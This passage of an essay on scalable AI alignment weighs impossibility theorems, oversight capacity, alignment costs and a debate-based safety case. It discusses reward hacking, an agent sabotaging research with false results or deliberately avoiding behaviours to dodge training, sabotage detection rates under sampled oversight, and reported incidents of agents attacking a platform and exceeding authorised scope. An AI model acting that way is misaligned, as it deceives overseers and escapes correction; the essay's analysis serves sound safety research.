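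Yao also extends the theorem to systems that are allowed some errors, but only if the tolerated error rate is below the smallest nonzero rate the system could have. A system within that limit therefore makes no errors. If it reads $m$ yes-or-no inputs and every combination is equally likely, the smallest nonzero rate is $2^{-m}$, which is about one in a billion for 30 inputs and one in $10^{30}$ for 100.

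According to Yao, society will demand an error rate below one in a billion from powerful systems, and this demand falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the more inputs a system has, the further one in a billion lies above the range that the theorem covers. About three billion clean random tests would establish such a rate, if the system behaved the same way in tests as in real use. Running that many tests would take a lot of resources, and the condition is doubtful, but neither problem is related to coNP.

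Yao also argues that the safe settings of a network's parameters have measure zero, so a random choice would never hit one. In a proof sketch, Yao infers this from the claim that some tiny change can always make a safe network unsafe. That doesn't follow, because a tiny change can also turn any irrational number into a rational one, yet almost every number is irrational. The claim itself is doubtful too, since a network that strongly favours refusing every request will still refuse after a small change to its parameters. Such a network is safe, though as useless as Christiano's spreadsheet. Safe policies were rare but not absent in Yao's own simulation, where 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%.

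### How much people and AI systems would have to communicate

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), revised as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives the most careful of these results. It treats alignment as reaching agreement among $N$ agents, some human and some AI, on $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They succeed if, with high probability, every pair ends up with expected scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other on every objective.

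Nayebi proves that in some cases any procedure needs a number of bits at least proportional to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Roughly, stating a number to within $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, and in the worst case each pair of agents must do this separately for each objective. The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

This isn't much for realistic numbers. With three agents, a million objectives and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes, up to a constant factor. It becomes a barrier only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for example if people need a separate objective for every state of the world. The $N^2$ factor comes from requiring people to agree with one another. If the AI system only has to agree with each of its overseers, the number of pairs grows in proportion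 to $N$.

One objection is that a pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs about human values, so feedback only has to point to it. Feedback still has to pick out one possibility among many, and someone has to supply that information at some stage, but information from ordinary text costs far less than information from expert raters.

Other bounds in the paper depend on the number of possible states, $D$. A hundred yes-or-no facts allow about $10^{30}$ states. For one class of procedures, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the number of bits grows in proportion to $D$. Nayebi shows that agents with limited computing power who learn by sampling can need a number of samples exponential in $D$ to find a disagreement about a very rare state. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

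The same limit applies to random testing, with the same exception. The agents in the theorem can learn about the objectives and one another's beliefs only by sampling, whereas the estimates for random networks in the previous section are computed from the weights. The theorem also shows only that agents can miss a rare disagreement, not that a trained system will find and exploit it.

Nayebi gives an example in which the upper bound on the number of steps two agents need to agree roughly on a single objective exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This bound applies to one procedure, which makes limited agents look almost exactly like perfect reasoners, and it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long. Nayebi advises agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. One candidate for such a set is corrigibility, a system's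 willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

### Why none of these is a proof of conflict

The papers use terms that sound like the three requirements but mean something else.

| Paper | Scalability | Alignment cost | Opacity-tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | The AI's capability doesn't appear. Costs grow with the variety of situations. | "Tractable" permits any polynomial cost, including one far above an unaligned rival's. | Raters are able to judge the outputs. |
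| Yao | Capability is the number of inputs on which a system can behave arbitrarily. | The cost is that of checking for perfect safety, with no comparison with a rival. | The checker has the complete system, and checking is hard anyway. |
| Nayebi | More capable systems may face more states, but the theorems don't require this. | The cost is bits or computing steps, with no comparison with a rival. | Agents need not explain their scores, but in the theorems about limited agents, people can evaluate every state. |

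The last column matters most. None of the theorems covers the case where people can't judge the work, which is the whole difficulty with the accelerator. If Yao's result were a practical barrier, it would apply to opaque and transparent systems alike, so giving up opacity-tolerance wouldn't help.

A proof that the three requirements conflict would have to include people with fixed abilities, a system that keeps improving, and the method's overhead relative to the best unaligned system. Some theorems come closer by proving limits on a particular tool, such as Li and colleagues' lower bound for debates that treat human judgement as a black box, but they don't rule out that a different tool could do better.

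### Whether to insist on the strict versions

One reply to Christiano is that his requirements may be neither necessary for a good outcome nor provably impossible. Suppose researchers spend years trying to guarantee that a system never fails badly. They never succeed, and they never find the obstruction that would tell them to stop. Meanwhile, every system that anyone actually trains turns out to be robust enough. The years were then mostly wasted. On this view, finding a fundamental obstruction would mainly take conceptual thinking, which rarely gives firm knowledge about something as messy as real AI systems. (The person who made this argument held that last point with less confidence, since conceptual thinking has sometimes been very important.)

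Christiano expected people to find the requirements too demanding, but he gave several reasons to aim for them besides the value of knowing exactly where an obstruction lies. If AI systems take over much of AI research, their capabilities may change too quickly for people to invent a new alignment method at each step. A method that works for every technique people can foresee is more likely to work for unforeseen ones. And if someone expects alignment to get easier once computers are faster, they should be able to explain how the extra computing will help, and a precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable method.

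The problem of obfuscated arguments is some evidence for each side. Researchers who wanted debate to work for arbitrarily capable systems found this specific obstacle, stated it precisely and designed new protocols to address it, which is the kind of progress Christiano hoped for. But they found it through experiments with people rather than by thought alone. The three impossibility papers suggest that the sceptic is right about how hard it is to recognise a fundamental obstruction.

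The choice between pursuing the full requirements and accepting a weaker version also depends on who is making it. A research group can work on a goal that may be impossible, because a partial result is still useful. A developer that has to decide next month whether to release a model needs to know which weaker version would be enough.

### Scalability only until AI can take over the research

A method may not have to work for every future system. If it works for systems that can do alignment research, those systems can develop the method for their successors. People then have to solve the problem only once, for systems not too far beyond human ability. Machines would produce the new inventions that Christiano didn't want to rely on.

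AI systems already do a good deal of research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and humans supervised the work. The figure also covers AI research in general, not just alignment. Researchers can measure whether a model has become faster or better at coding, but not whether it has become honest about things nobody can check. For example, Anthropic's agents for weak-to-strong training did very well where a server could score them against known answers, but their work gave no clear gain on a production model.

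The main objection is that somebody has to check the AI's research. People may be unable to tell whether an argument that a training method makes models honest is sound, just as they may be unable to judge an argument that an accelerator will work. If they rely on the argument anyway, they are treating the AI that did the research as a trusted overseer.

Even when people can judge each result, there may be too many to check. Suppose AI agents produce 100,000 results a year and 50 people each check one a week. Together they check 2,600 a year, or 2.6%. If 1% of all results are false, a random sample of that size will almost certainly reveal the problem. But if only ten are false, the chance of finding even one is about 23%, and the next model's safety could depend on those ten. People can check the most important results first, but only if they know which those are. Adding AI reviewers helps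 less if they make the same mistakes as the agents that produced the results.

Under this weaker requirement, the method has to be reliable at only one level of capability, but at that level it still has to produce systems whose judgement about alignment people can trust.

### Higher costs if developers coordinate

Whether society could cope with aligned AI that costs twice as much, as Christiano thought it might, depends on what rivals do. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every $T$ months. A developer whose method multiplies the cost by $k$ can then train the same system for the original price after waiting

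$$T \log_2 k$$

months. If $T$ is eight, a 10% tax costs about one month and a doubling costs eight. A method that costs ten times as much puts the developer more than two years behind. If everyone pays, nobody falls behind anyone else, but the benefits of the technology arrive later.

Christiano warned that without coordination, the most efficient systems would by default belong to whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. He thought limits would be very hard to enforce within one country and even harder to enforce between countries.

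In 2026 developers did accept some delays. After OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, it paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

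These pauses show that leading developers will give up weeks of progress, and sometimes a product, after something has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence that developers would pay for an expensive method before anything goes wrong, and keep paying for it. A pause is temporary, but a method that doubles the cost of training would add that expense to every model.

Anthropic's commitments have also become more dependent on its competitors. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead, which is close to Hubinger's standard of a reasonable lead. This condition makes sense for a single company, but it leaves the least time for alignment when the race is closest.

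In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that. Neither company can coordinate the industry's pace alone, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary. Evaluators cost little compared with a slower pace, so the agreement so far covers the cheapest part of the proposal.

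### Limiting what people have to take on trust

Developers can also keep the requirement of low cost and give up some independence from human understanding. One way is to use AI only for tasks where people can judge the result or where the result comes with a check, such as a proof that a small program can verify. Yao proposes the stricter approach of limiting the complexity of the systems themselves so that verification stays feasible.

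A powerful, opaque system can work together with a small controller that can be checked. Suppose the opaque system plans how to run the accelerator, and the controller decides whether to carry out each command. If the controller reads 20 yes-or-no signals, there are only about a million possible combinations, and a computer can check them all. With 60 signals there would be about $10^{18}$, and checking would need a cleverer method than trying them all. People don't have to understand the planner, because the controller will refuse any command that breaks the listed rules. The controller doesn't protect against dangers that nobody listed or that the signals don't capture.

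Requiring checkable outputs can also reduce performance, because the best designs may be ones that nobody can check. Christiano thought that giving up superhuman performance altogether would waste an enormous amount of value, and that it would last only as long as everyone with access to AI held back. Relaxing the opacity-tolerance requirement therefore tends to increase the performance loss, and developers need to coordinate if that loss is large.

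The size of this loss depends on the task. Software companies may lose little, because they already reject code that fails its tests and could ask for proofs of the most important parts. For scientific theories or economic policy, most of the value may lie in outputs that nobody can check quickly.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. They relax several requirements at once, and their argument depends on four claims.

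1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The use can tolerate some errors.

The first claim assumes that training has explored enough to get close to the best play, and Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee of this. If an agent never points out a certain kind of flaw in its own work, training can't reward it for doing so, and an agent that understood this could avoid some behaviours on purpose. A good score in debates would then not show that better and more honest play was possible.

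The second claim needs a debate procedure in which honesty is a winning strategy, despite obfuscated arguments and the judge's mistakes. The third relies on continued training, because the agent will meet new kinds of problem in its work. The developer therefore keeps holding debates about that work and updating the agent on the verdicts. In ordinary sparse oversight, the expensive judgements can stop when training does, but here the developer has to pay for them for as long as it uses the agent.

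The fourth claim is the biggest concession. Continued training corrects the agent only after it has started to go wrong, so some bad work gets through. If the developer holds debates on a random 1% of results, and a debate exposes a false result 70% of the time, each act of sabotage has a 0.7% chance of detection. On average, the agent will commit about 143 acts of sabotage by the time one is detected. Debating 10% of results lowers the average to about 14 but requires ten times as many debates. One detection may also not be enough to train the behaviour away.

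This is acceptable only if the stakes of each result are low, so that serious harm would take many false results over a long time. Much research meets this condition, because later experiments tend to expose a false finding before anyone relies on it heavily. But a single error could do great harm in the design of an accelerator that people will build only once, or in a report that the next model is safe to release. If developers want AI agents to take over alignment research, the agents' most important conclusions will also carry this risk, so developers would have to hold a debate on each one or confirm it in some other way before acting on it.

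Buhl and colleagues present the argument as a sketch and list the research problems someone would have to solve to make it convincing. Even a complete version would cover only one kind of agent in one kind of job.
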